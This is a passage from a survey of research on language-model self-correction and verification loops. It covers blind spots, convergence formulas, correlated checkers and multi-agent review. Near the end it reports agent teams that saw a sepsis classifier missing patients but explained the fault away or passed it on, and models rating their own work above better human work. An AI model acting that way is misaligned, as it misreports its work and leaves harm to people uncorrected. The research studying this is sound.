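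Newer models locate errors better if their reasoning comes in separate steps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. They had each model write one step at a time and then name the first wrong step. The software went back to that point and let the model continue afresh. For comparison, they joined the steps into one continuous text and asked the model to quote the faulty passage.

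An oracle label selected the wrong answers, so the models did not have to detect that an answer was wrong. When the reasoning was split into separate steps, they restarted from error-free text in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% when it was continuous text. A restart from error-free text was 2.7 times as likely to lead to the right answer as one from text containing an error. Larger models located errors more precisely. The error locations treated as correct were the consensus of three Claude models, which agreed unanimously 68% of the time, so the percentages are better for comparing the two formats than as absolute measures.

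Without the label, the main problem became noticing which answers were wrong. Averaged across rounds, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers, a false-accept rate (the share of wrong answers that a checker passes) of about 24%, and left 74.9% of right answers alone. As the rounds went on, they flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised fewer of the right ones.

Part of that decline probably occurs because answers the model accepts leave the loop, so later rounds contain a growing share of problems on which it rejects right answers. The decline therefore doesn't prove that the model gets worse at judging any particular answer, but a right answer produced in a late round is unlikely to be accepted. Over the whole process, the loop still corrected 10.8% of the answers that were initially wrong and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

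Small models also have trouble correcting errors that have been pointed out to them. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and sports questions. Each model saw its own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, then wrote a hint of one to three sentences that did not reveal the answer. When it tried the question again with the hint, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Telling a model that its answer was wrong and asking again raised accuracy by 2.45 points, although this comparison left out some combinations of model and test.

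The hints were often too general or illogical, and longer hints tended to come with smaller gains. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when given the true answer will also fail without it. That is reasonable for their task, which was to explain an error in three sentences without revealing the answer. But a model may be able to fix its own work without being good at teaching in this way.

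### Self-Correction Bench

Whether a model corrects an error can depend on where the error appears in the conversation. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the model pointed out that 1 + 1 is 2 when the user's message said it was 3, but ended its turn without correcting the same error in its own reply.

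Tsui tested 14 open models that had not been trained for long reasoning. The material was 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with planted mistakes, and 448 mathematical solutions with errors that language models had really made. The measure, which Tsui calls the Self-Correction Blind Spot, is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

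Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested in addition to the 14 open models, solved 88.4% of the GSM8K problems when the error was in the user's message and 32.8% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.328/0.884, or 63%. The average for the 14 open models was 64.5%, which means they made roughly two thirds fewer successful corrections when the error was in their own reply than when it was in the user's message.

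Tsui points out that this number doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. To examine that, Tsui took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Moving the errors therefore helped the models catch some, but they still missed the great majority.

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. People who write example answers for a model rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", and found that the median example in five ordinary training sets contained none. In OpenThoughts3, a set written by a reasoning model, the median was 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from another such set reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models already trained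 for reasoning had little or no blind spot.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no additional training. When the errors were in its own reply, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it reached in its reasoning mode. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix most of the planted errors.

Tsui also examined the internal activations of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The average difference between activations in the two conditions gave a direction that encodes whether the error is in the user's turn or the model's. Shifting the activations toward the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors, while a random shift of the same size mostly had little effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

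These results may not carry over to a checking loop, for two reasons. First, putting the error in the user's message also gives the model a new turn, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the new turn from that of whose error it is. A loop that sends a request for review already provides a new turn. Second, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a prompt that makes a model doubt itself will look good on this test even if it would also make the model abandon right answers.

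### How accuracy changes from round to round

The effect of a review depends on what happens to right answers as well as wrong ones. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure this with two probabilities. The confidence level (CL) is the probability that a correct answer stays correct after one round, and the critique score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. Neither depends on the model pointing out an error, so CS counts lucky second attempts as well as real repairs.

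If a loop revises only the answers that a checker flags, the three abilities determine both numbers. CS is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, multiplied by the share of those flagged answers that the revision repairs. The loss of right answers, 1 − CL, is the share of right answers that the checker flags, multiplied by the share of those flagged answers that the revision spoils. Locating the error helps with the repair and may also limit the damage to right answers.

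Let Accₜ be the accuracy after t rounds. Before round t, a share Accₜ₋₁ of the answers is right, and a fraction CL of these stays right. The remaining share, 1 − Accₜ₋₁, is wrong, and a fraction CS of it becomes right. Adding the two gives

Accₜ = CL × Accₜ₋₁ + CS × (1 − Accₜ₋₁).

Accuracy stops changing at the value L for which L = CL × L + CS × (1 − L). Solving for L gives

L = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

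Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation shows how fast accuracy gets there:

Accₜ − L = (CL − CS) × (Accₜ₋₁ − L).

Each round multiplies the distance between the accuracy and its limit by CL − CS. This factor is normally between 0 and 1, because a model is more likely to end a round with a right answer if it started with one. After t rounds, the distance is (CL − CS)ᵗ times its starting value, so the effect of the starting accuracy shrinks toward zero.

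Each round of self-correction spoils some right answers and repairs some wrong ones. Accuracy tends to fall when most answers are right, because there are many to spoil and few to repair, and to rise when most are wrong. It settles where the number spoiled in each round equals the number repaired. Yang and colleagues checked this by giving Llama-3-8B sets of first answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, and all six sets ended at the same accuracy.

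A loop therefore helps only if the producer starts below the limit. In Tyen and colleagues' object-tracking task, CL was 0.933 and CS was 0.439, which puts the limit at about 87%. They calculate that one round would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. If we count Samanta and colleagues' whole loop as one round, which made 3.9% of right answers wrong and corrected 10.8% of wrong ones, the limit is about 73%.

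The prompt can change the limit that accuracy approaches. Asking "Are you sure?" makes models abandon right answers, which lowers CL. When Yang and colleagues tested this prompt on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell round after round toward a lower limit.

An oracle label, which stops the loop as soon as an answer is right, sets CL to 1. The limit is then 1 as well, and the share of wrong answers shrinks by the same factor each time:

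1 − Accₜ = (1 − CS)ᵗ × (1 − Acc₀).

Any CS above zero is enough, even that of a program that guesses. The problem with the early RCI and Reflexion results is an instance of this. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) separates the same two rates, calling the loss of right answers "corruption", and notes that Liu and Meng independently built a similar two-state model in 2026.

### Worked cases from one round of review

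Stav and colleagues, whose five models gained most from review on satisfiability problems, also counted how many answers changed in each direction, which is enough to calculate CL and CS. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 75.6% of the satisfiability problems right and lost none of them in review, so its CL was 1.00. Review corrected 17.9% of all its answers and left 6.4% wrong, so its CS was 17.9 / (17.9 + 6.4), or about 0.74.

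On the multiple-choice questions of BBEH, the same model started with 35% right. Review kept 21.75% right and turned 13.25% wrong, so CL was 21.75 / 35, or 0.62. It corrected 12.75% and left 52.25% wrong, which makes CS 12.75 / 65, or 0.20. The limit is

0.196 / (1 − 0.621 + 0.196) = 0.34.

The table adds two other cases from the same data. Stav and colleagues ran only one round, so the values for later rounds illustrate what the formula would give if CL and CS stayed the same.

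| Model and test | CL | CS | First answer | Round 1, measured | Round 2, projected | Round 3, projected | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 1.00 | 0.74 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 0.94 | 0.50 | 34.6 | 65.0 | 78.4 | 84.4 | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.20 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 34 |
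| Gemini Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 0.97 | 0.25 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 88 |

Claude Haiku's score on BBEH stayed steady because the changes to its answers almost cancelled out. About a quarter of the answers switched between right and wrong in a single round. If answers kept switching at the same rates, one round of this loop would take a set of answers from 80% right to 54%.

The projection to 100% on satisfiability depends on a CL of exactly 1, which is based on the model spoiling none of 177 right answers. The true rate at which it spoils right answers could still be as high as about 1.7%, which would lower the limit to about 98%. A small rate of loss matters more as the number of rounds grows, because the model could spoil a right answer in any round.

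### Whether the two rates stay constant

Yang and colleagues assume that CL and CS are the same in every round. For Llama-3-8B, they measured both over several rounds and found them nearly constant. For other models, they compared predicted accuracy with actual accuracy over five rounds, and the curves fitted well. They did this for eight models on BoolQ and for GLM4-9B on eight tests. The prompt asked the question again and included only the latest answer. *Self-Refine*, by contrast, keeps all earlier drafts and comments in the input, so its second round differs from its first in more than the answer being reviewed.

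The average rates can change between rounds even if the rates for each question stay the same. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, and in each round the model has an 80% chance of repairing each of 50 and no chance of repairing the rest. The first round repairs 40, so CS is 0.40. That leaves 10 answers the model can repair and 50 it can't. The second round repairs 8 of these 60, so CS drops to 0.13. Projecting from the first round would give 24 repairs. Accuracy would never reach 100%, even with an oracle label.

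*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the share of image tasks an agent had solved by each attempt. The share rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 70% on the second, 75% on the third and about 79% by the fifth. The first retry solved 21% of the tasks still unsolved, the second about 17%, and the last two about 8% each. If every retry had solved 21% of those remaining, the total would have reached 85%. After the third attempt, the agent mostly repeated earlier plans with small changes.

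Li's results are mixed on this point. If each round repaired the same share of the remaining errors as a single request did, and every repair held, three rounds would fix 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's and 42% of DeepSeek's. The actual figures were 68%, 61% and 20%. The two weaker models came close to the prediction, while DeepSeek made almost no progress after the first round. This would fit the idea that DeepSeek's errors were deeper, though again there were only 30 of them.

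*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) compared two policies over three rounds on six tests. When the system always replaced the old attempt with the new one, Qwen3-4B kept improving, but Qwen3-8B peaked at the second round and then declined slightly. If the rates are constant and CL − CS is positive, accuracy can only move steadily toward its limit. A real rise and fall would mean that at least one of those conditions did not hold, but a decline this small may be chance. When the system accepted a new attempt only if it raised a score, it did better in the first round than under the other policy, but further rounds added nothing.

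The form of the answer also matters. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that open-ended answers often improved in the first one or two rounds and then drifted in meaning, while models tended to stick with their multiple-choice answers. Neither kind improved consistently with more rounds. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reported better results from refinement, which kept correcting wrong answers in later rounds and made few right answers wrong.

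CL and CS are therefore useful for a rough forecast. A developer who has sample questions with known answers can run one round, calculate the limit, and drop the loop if the limit is no higher than the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest calculating the limit for each candidate prompt in the same way and choosing the prompt with the highest. Forecasting the fifth round from the first is much less reliable.

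### Stopping and rolling back

Later rounds add little and can do harm, so a loop needs a rule for when to stop, and preferably a way to return to an earlier draft. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) borrows both from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the heating. In *CyberCorrect*, an error detector corresponds to the thermometer, a controller writes the instructions for each revision, and the producer corresponds to the heating.

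The detector combines three signals into an error score s between 0 and 1:

s = 0.4d + 0.35u + 0.25v.

The model solves the problem five more times, and d is the share of solutions that disagree with the most common answer. The term u is the model's stated doubt about its least certain step. The last term, v, is 1 if the model finds a step that doesn't follow from the one before, and 0 otherwise. The detector also outputs the error's location and type, and the controller adjusts its request to the type. For a calculation error, for example, it prompts the model to redo the arithmetic in that step. If s is above 0.7, the controller has the model rewrite everything from the faulty step onward.

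Four rules govern the loop:

- It stops when the score changes by less than 0.05 from one round to the next.
- It stops when the answer returns to what it was two rounds earlier, and picks the stored draft with the lowest score.
- If a revision raises the score by more than 0.1, the system goes back to the previous draft.
- It never runs more than three rounds.

The rule about small changes saves effort but doesn't guarantee quality, since a score can settle while the answer is still wrong. The rollback rule is meant to raise CL by undoing harmful revisions, but it can undo only those the detector flags.

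Wu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, most of which contained one planted error. Its final accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 58.4% without correction, 67.5% for a vote over five answers, and 73.6% for chain-of-verification, the best of the other methods. They then removed one part of the system at a time. In the table, overshoot is the share of tasks in which the error score rose by more than 0.1 after a revision, and oscillation is the share in which the answer changed and then changed back.

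| Version | Accuracy | Overshoot | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Without the error detector | 72.4% | 19.3% | 12.1% |
| With generic revision requests | 74.2% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Without stated confidence | 76.3% | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Without the stopping rules | 76.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |
| Without rollback | 77.1% | 15.6% | 4.2% |

The detector and the specific requests contributed most to accuracy, which agrees with the earlier evidence that noticing and locating errors are the weak points. Stopping and rollback added about 3 points each. The system's lead over chain-of-verification was smaller on two public tests (3.2 points).

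The gains shrank quickly as more rounds were allowed. Accuracy was 73.4% with one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four. The first round added 15.0 points, the second 4.8 and the third 1.6. Each gain after the first was about a third of the previous one, as the formula with constant rates predicts. The formula also predicts a gain of about half a point from the fourth round, but half a point is only two or three tasks.

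Overshoot measures harm only indirectly, because it relies on the system's own error score. On 100 human-labelled tasks, that score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's judgements of how serious the errors were, which is good but leaves room for mistakes. Wu and colleagues also report that the system corrected 68.7% of the answers that were wrong at first. Together with the accuracies before and after, this implies that about 12% of the initially right answers were wrong at the end, despite the rollback. The same calculation gives about 15% for chain-of-verification. Most of the system's advantage therefore came from repairing more wrong answers, and the rest from protecting right ones.

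The system also made 14.7 calls to the model per task, compared with 6.2 for chain-of-verification and 5 for the vote. A simpler version that used only the disagreement among fresh solutions, with at most two rounds, reached 77.9% with 7.3 calls. Wu and colleagues describe control theory as a vocabulary for design and do not prove that the loop converges on correct answers. In their system, the model that wrote the answer also supplies every part of the score, whereas the score in Hammar and colleagues' loop came from running the code. An error that the model consistently misses can therefore pass the detector, the stopping rules and the rollback.

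## Using a second model as the checker

A supervisor model might catch errors that a producer misses when rereading its own work, because the supervisor has a fresh context, different training or more computation. Many experiments change more than one of these at once, so it is often unclear which of them produced a gain.

### Debate between copies of one model

In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Du and colleagues reported large gains from this method on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 1,319 problems, using the same prompts and three copies of GPT-3.5. One model answering once, without debate, was right 76.7% of the time.

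| Answers written per question | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 (one round) | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 (two rounds) | 88.2 |

Du and colleagues had compared a debate among three copies with a vote over three answers. On that comparison, the debate is slightly ahead, at 83.0% to 82.5%. But three copies write nine answers in a two-round debate, and a vote over nine answers is right 88.2% of the time, solving about 69 more problems than the debate. Comparing the debate with a three-answer vote would therefore credit it with an improvement that six extra samples would have brought anyway. Even matching the number of answers favours the debate a little, because each copy also processes the other copies' answers as input.

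Huang and colleagues describe the debate as another kind of vote, in which the models pick the winning answer rather than a count deciding it. The debate may have done worse because only its first three answers are independent samples, whereas all nine are in the ordinary vote, and a persuasive mistake in one of those three can spread to the rest. The result covers one model from 2023 on one test, and because the debaters were copies of each other, it doesn't show what a different model would add.

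### A loop that solved Olympiad problems

The best evidence in favour of separate checking comes from mathematical proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used separate calls to one model to solve, verify and refine problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students that requires complete proofs. The loop works as follows:

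1. The model writes a proof, under instructions that value rigour above reaching an answer and allow it to submit a partial result.
2. It reviews the proof and tries to improve it.
3. A new call, the verifier, goes through the proof step by step and writes a bug report. It sorts problems into critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps in justification. Its instructions forbid it to fix anything.
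4. An optional further call removes mistaken complaints from the bug report.
5. The model revises the proof in light of the report, and the loop returns to the verifier.

The system accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly on each problem, with no web search, code or other tools.

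The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of the three models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The baseline comes from MathArena, a group that tests models on competition problems. It had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best one for human graders, who gave Gemini 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang report their own result as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. The baseline scores are not multiples of one sixth, so they must include partial credit or average several runs. The two scales therefore differ slightly, but by far too little to explain the gap between the loop and the baseline.

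MathArena also ran the loop on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code was public. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loop scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 contestants. The same model without the loop scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

The same model solves and verifies, so different training cannot explain this success. One likely reason is that the loop lets the model think for longer about a single proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens in one call, and proving even a trivial fact may take a few thousand. Huang and Yang found that the first call almost always reached the limit and produced mostly poor proofs. Each later call lets the model use up to 32,768 more tokens on the same proof. The 32 baseline attempts may have used a lot of computation in total, but each started from scratch and had to stop at the same limit.

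Voting works no better for proofs than for essays, so the need to choose among proofs may also matter. The baseline left the choice to the model, while the loop tests each proof against a strict standard and discards those that fail. Proofs also suit this kind of checking because a checker can test each step using only what is written down, as with the satisfiability problems on which self-review worked well.

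It is unclear how the loop would compare with another method given the same computation. An accepted proof takes at least seven calls, two for writing and five for verification, but Huang and Yang do not report how many calls or runs each problem took. They write that their verifier seldom misses critical errors but give no figures. On the sixth problem, the loop failed to produce a valid proof with any of the three models. Gemini's attempt rested on a false claim about where tiles could lie in a grid.

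### What different training adds

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, common sense and factual knowledge. They measured how much a verifier helps if the producer keeps writing new answers until the verifier accepts one. They call this verifier gain and define it as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For example, if 500 of 1,000 answers are right and the verifier accepts all of those plus 150 wrong ones, then 77% of the accepted answers are right (500 of 650), and the gain is 27 percentage points.

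Verification helped least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked other models in its family, and usually most when it checked models from another family. It generally helped less the more the two models' answers resembled each other. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks.

Among the 21 models that had received further training after the initial stage, the more accurate ones had higher false-accept rates on their own answers and on their relatives' answers, but slightly lower ones on answers from other families. This may be because, as Tie and colleagues suggested, strong models do much of their checking before they answer. The errors that survive this checking are probably ones the model has trouble seeing. To test whether models check their work this early, Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found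 them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Similarity between models matters because their errors can be correlated. Two checkers' errors are correlated if one is more likely to miss a mistake when the other has missed it. Suppose a producer writes 100 wrong answers, and each checker passes 30 of them. If their misses are independent, about 9 wrong answers get past both checkers. If they miss exactly the same ones, all 30 get through, as they would with only one checker. A producer and its checker can also share a weakness, making the checker least reliable on the mistakes the producer actually makes.

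### Models checking their own errors and each other's

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) measured this directly by having six small open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient each model was overall and how convincing its errors were.

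All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. The odds of acceptance (the chance that the checker accepts an answer divided by the chance that it rejects it) were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. A checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end. When each model reviewed only its own answers, it accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

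The fresh context had therefore not removed the problem. Jin and colleagues next hid the earlier answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of cases it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer. So most of these errors did not come from the model seeing its earlier answer.

A narrower question worked better. The model first identified a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, and a fresh call then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the right ones. Medical images are hard for a checker, and the false-accept rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower in a sample of general images. The study also ran a five-round loop in which the checker's verdicts guided revision. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong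 and accepted, and the loop corrected no more than 5.9%.

Using a different model as the checker has limited benefit, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

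Models from the same company agreed slightly more than others, by about 2 percentage points on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they were from different companies. One reason may be that accurate models fail mainly on questions with one very plausible wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also make errors match, since two models that both gave the true answer would both be marked wrong.

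Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated models less accurate than the marker, because their wrong answers passed whenever the marker had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because their right answers failed on questions the marker had got wrong. A weak supervisor therefore limits how high a stronger model can score.

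These findings do not contradict the larger gains that Lu and colleagues found across families. If two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions both miss, they still differ on the other 40%, and one may be right on questions the other misses. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, March 2026) uses such differences to detect possible errors. A second model reads the first model's answer, and software records the probability that the second model gives each token. In one example, Llama-3-8B wrote that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gave the token "1942" a low probability, which flagged the answer as a likely error.

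If the answer has T tokens and pₜ is the probability that the second model gives to token t, the warning score is

exp(−(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)).

The score is high when the second model assigns the answer a low probability. Computing it takes only one pass through that model, which doesn't have to generate any text. Gorbett and Jana measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average was 0.73 for this score and 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty.

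The second model did not have to be more capable than the first. On MMLU, the size of the gap in ability made no clear difference, and models of similar size from different families worked well. The results were weaker on other tests. On factual questions that came with a source text, Llama's own uncertainty predicted its errors better than Qwen's surprise did (0.885 to 0.772). The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters. The method does not flag the error when both models favour the same wrong answer.

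A model may also misjudge its own output when a task has no single right answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, and they preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which the tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. In work like this, a model's idea of what is good affects both what it produces and how it judges the result, so it may approve its own draft for the same reasons it wrote it that way.

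### What repeated checks can achieve

If one check misses 30% of errors, a developer might run five. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) considers a system that returns an answer only if it passes every check. The paper works out how adding checks affects reliability, meaning the share of returned answers that are right, when the checks tend to miss the same errors.

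Let p be the share of the producer's answers that are right, and let α be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. This chance varies, since some errors are obvious and others are tempting. Suppose for now that right answers always pass. A wrong answer passes k checks with probability αᵏ. Let mₖ be the average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers. After k checks, a share p of the original answers is right and still there, and a share (1 − p) × mₖ is wrong and still there. The reliability is therefore

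rₖ = p / (p + (1 − p) × mₖ).

Han's example has half the answers right and an average false-accept rate of 0.3. If every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, the checks are independent, and m₅ is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. That gives

r₅ = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0024) = 99.8%.

For the correlated case, Han lets α follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average of α is a / (a + b), and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 1 / (a + b + 1). Setting a to 0.7 and b to 1.63 makes both equal to 0.3. The average mₖ is then a product of k factors, starting with a / (a + b), then (a + 1) / (a + b + 1), and so on. For five checks,

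m₅ = 0.30 × 0.51 × 0.62 × 0.69 × 0.74 = 0.049,

and the reliability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049), or 95.3%.

Each factor is the chance that a check accepts a wrong answer that has passed all the earlier checks. The first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers it receives, and the fifth accepts 74%. The rate rises because the early checks remove the obvious errors, leaving mostly errors that this checker tends to miss. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong.

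| Checks | Wrong answers left, independent | Reliability, independent | Wrong answers left, correlated | Reliability, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 76.9% | 150 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 91.7% | 76.5 | 86.7% |
| 3 | 13.5 | 97.4% | 47.7 | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 99.8% | 24.5 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 99.999% | 9.1 | 98.2% |

A developer who measured a single check could not tell the two cases apart. Anyone who assumes independence will underestimate the number of remaining errors by a factor of about 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten.

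Blind spots set a ceiling on what more checks can do. In the example above, every error has some chance of being caught, so reliability still creeps towards 100%. Suppose instead that the checker always accepts a share q of the wrong answers. For these, α is 1, and αᵏ stays at 1 however large k becomes. For the others, αᵏ shrinks towards zero. The average mₖ therefore falls towards q and never below it, and the reliability can't rise above

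r = p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If half the answers are right and the checker's blind spot covers 10% of the errors, the ceiling on accuracy is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. Of 1,000 answers, the system would eventually return the 500 right ones and 50 wrong ones. A better producer or a checker with a smaller blind spot raises the ceiling, but running the same checker again does not.

This matters for the five verifications in Huang and Yang's loop. They argue that if the verifier misses an error once, it will probably catch it in a later run. That holds for errors with a moderate chance of getting through, but not for errors the model consistently misses. A loop in which the same model writes and verifies is likely to have some of these.

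### When more checks do harm

Real checkers also reject some right answers. In Han's second example, the first check accepts 67% of the right answers on average and 30% of the wrong ones. As before, the chance of acceptance varies from answer to answer. Reliability rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty.

The fall begins when the checker accepts a larger share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. At the fifth check, it accepts 75.0% of the right answers and 74.2% of the wrong ones, so the check still helps slightly. At the sixth, it accepts 76.5% of the right ones and 77.7% of the wrong ones. A long series of checks favours answers that are almost certain to pass every time, and in this example those include some of the wrong answers but few of the right ones. The series also rejects most of the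 right answers. Of 500, about 91 survive five checks and about 5 survive twenty.

All the tests of this model use synthetic data. Han generated 4,000 cases from the model and checked that the proposed method could recover the numbers used to generate them. With eight verdicts per wrong answer, the method predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. This shows that the estimates are sound if real checkers behave as the model assumes, but the tests cannot establish whether they do. Han cites Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* as evidence that blind spots are large in practice, but misreads its 64.5% as the share of errors that survive self-checking.

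A developer could roughly estimate the correlation by collecting a producer's wrong answers and running the checker at least twice on each. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer were barely enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, and a clear distinction took about fifty. If the correlation is high, Han recommends changing the checker instead of adding checks, for example by using a model from another family or a tool that tests the answer.

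*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an outside supervisor brought nearly all its benefit at low to moderate frequencies of review. The study used models that train themselves on problems they invent, which can make them less safe. A supervisor model with 30 billion parameters reviewed the training and wrote comments, which were added to the smaller models' instructions for the next steps. For one model with 8 billion parameters, attempts to get harmful output succeeded 7.9% of the time, compared with 11.2% after training with fixed written guidance. Compared with ordinary self-training, mathematics scores rose for three of the six models and fell for the other three.

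### Why a named lead helped when mutual review did not

On larger jobs, a developer may divide the work among several models and have them review each other. A model that reviews only one part will miss errors in how the parts fit together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied such teams in November 2026. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

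In one task, the team wrote a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the 28 cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, which comes to $108,000, and the total budget was $100,000. The researchers scored safety as the share of cases caught, and compared each team with a single agent built on the same model.

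With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't use a model's ability, or its results on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

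Srinivasan and colleagues tried three forms of review: a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. In each form, a programmer could not finish a part of the program until a reviewer approved it. None of them reliably closed the gap. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it either, and neither did an instruction that made every programmer personally responsible for that safety.

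Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed it to change any file. The lead alone had uneven results with two of the models. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

The researchers favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, a term from studies of why bystanders in a group may fail to help someone in an emergency. The project files contained everything a programmer needed to test the finished classifier, but no model had the specific job of testing it. Models that noticed the classifier was missing patients often left the problem alone, explained it away or passed it on. Developers normally want a model to keep to its assigned task, but in these teams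 that meant eight models could see a fault in the whole system without any of them taking responsibility for it.

To test this explanation, the researchers used a model to check the records of each run for whether anyone had tested the full program, found that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team remained after adjusting for those three behaviours.

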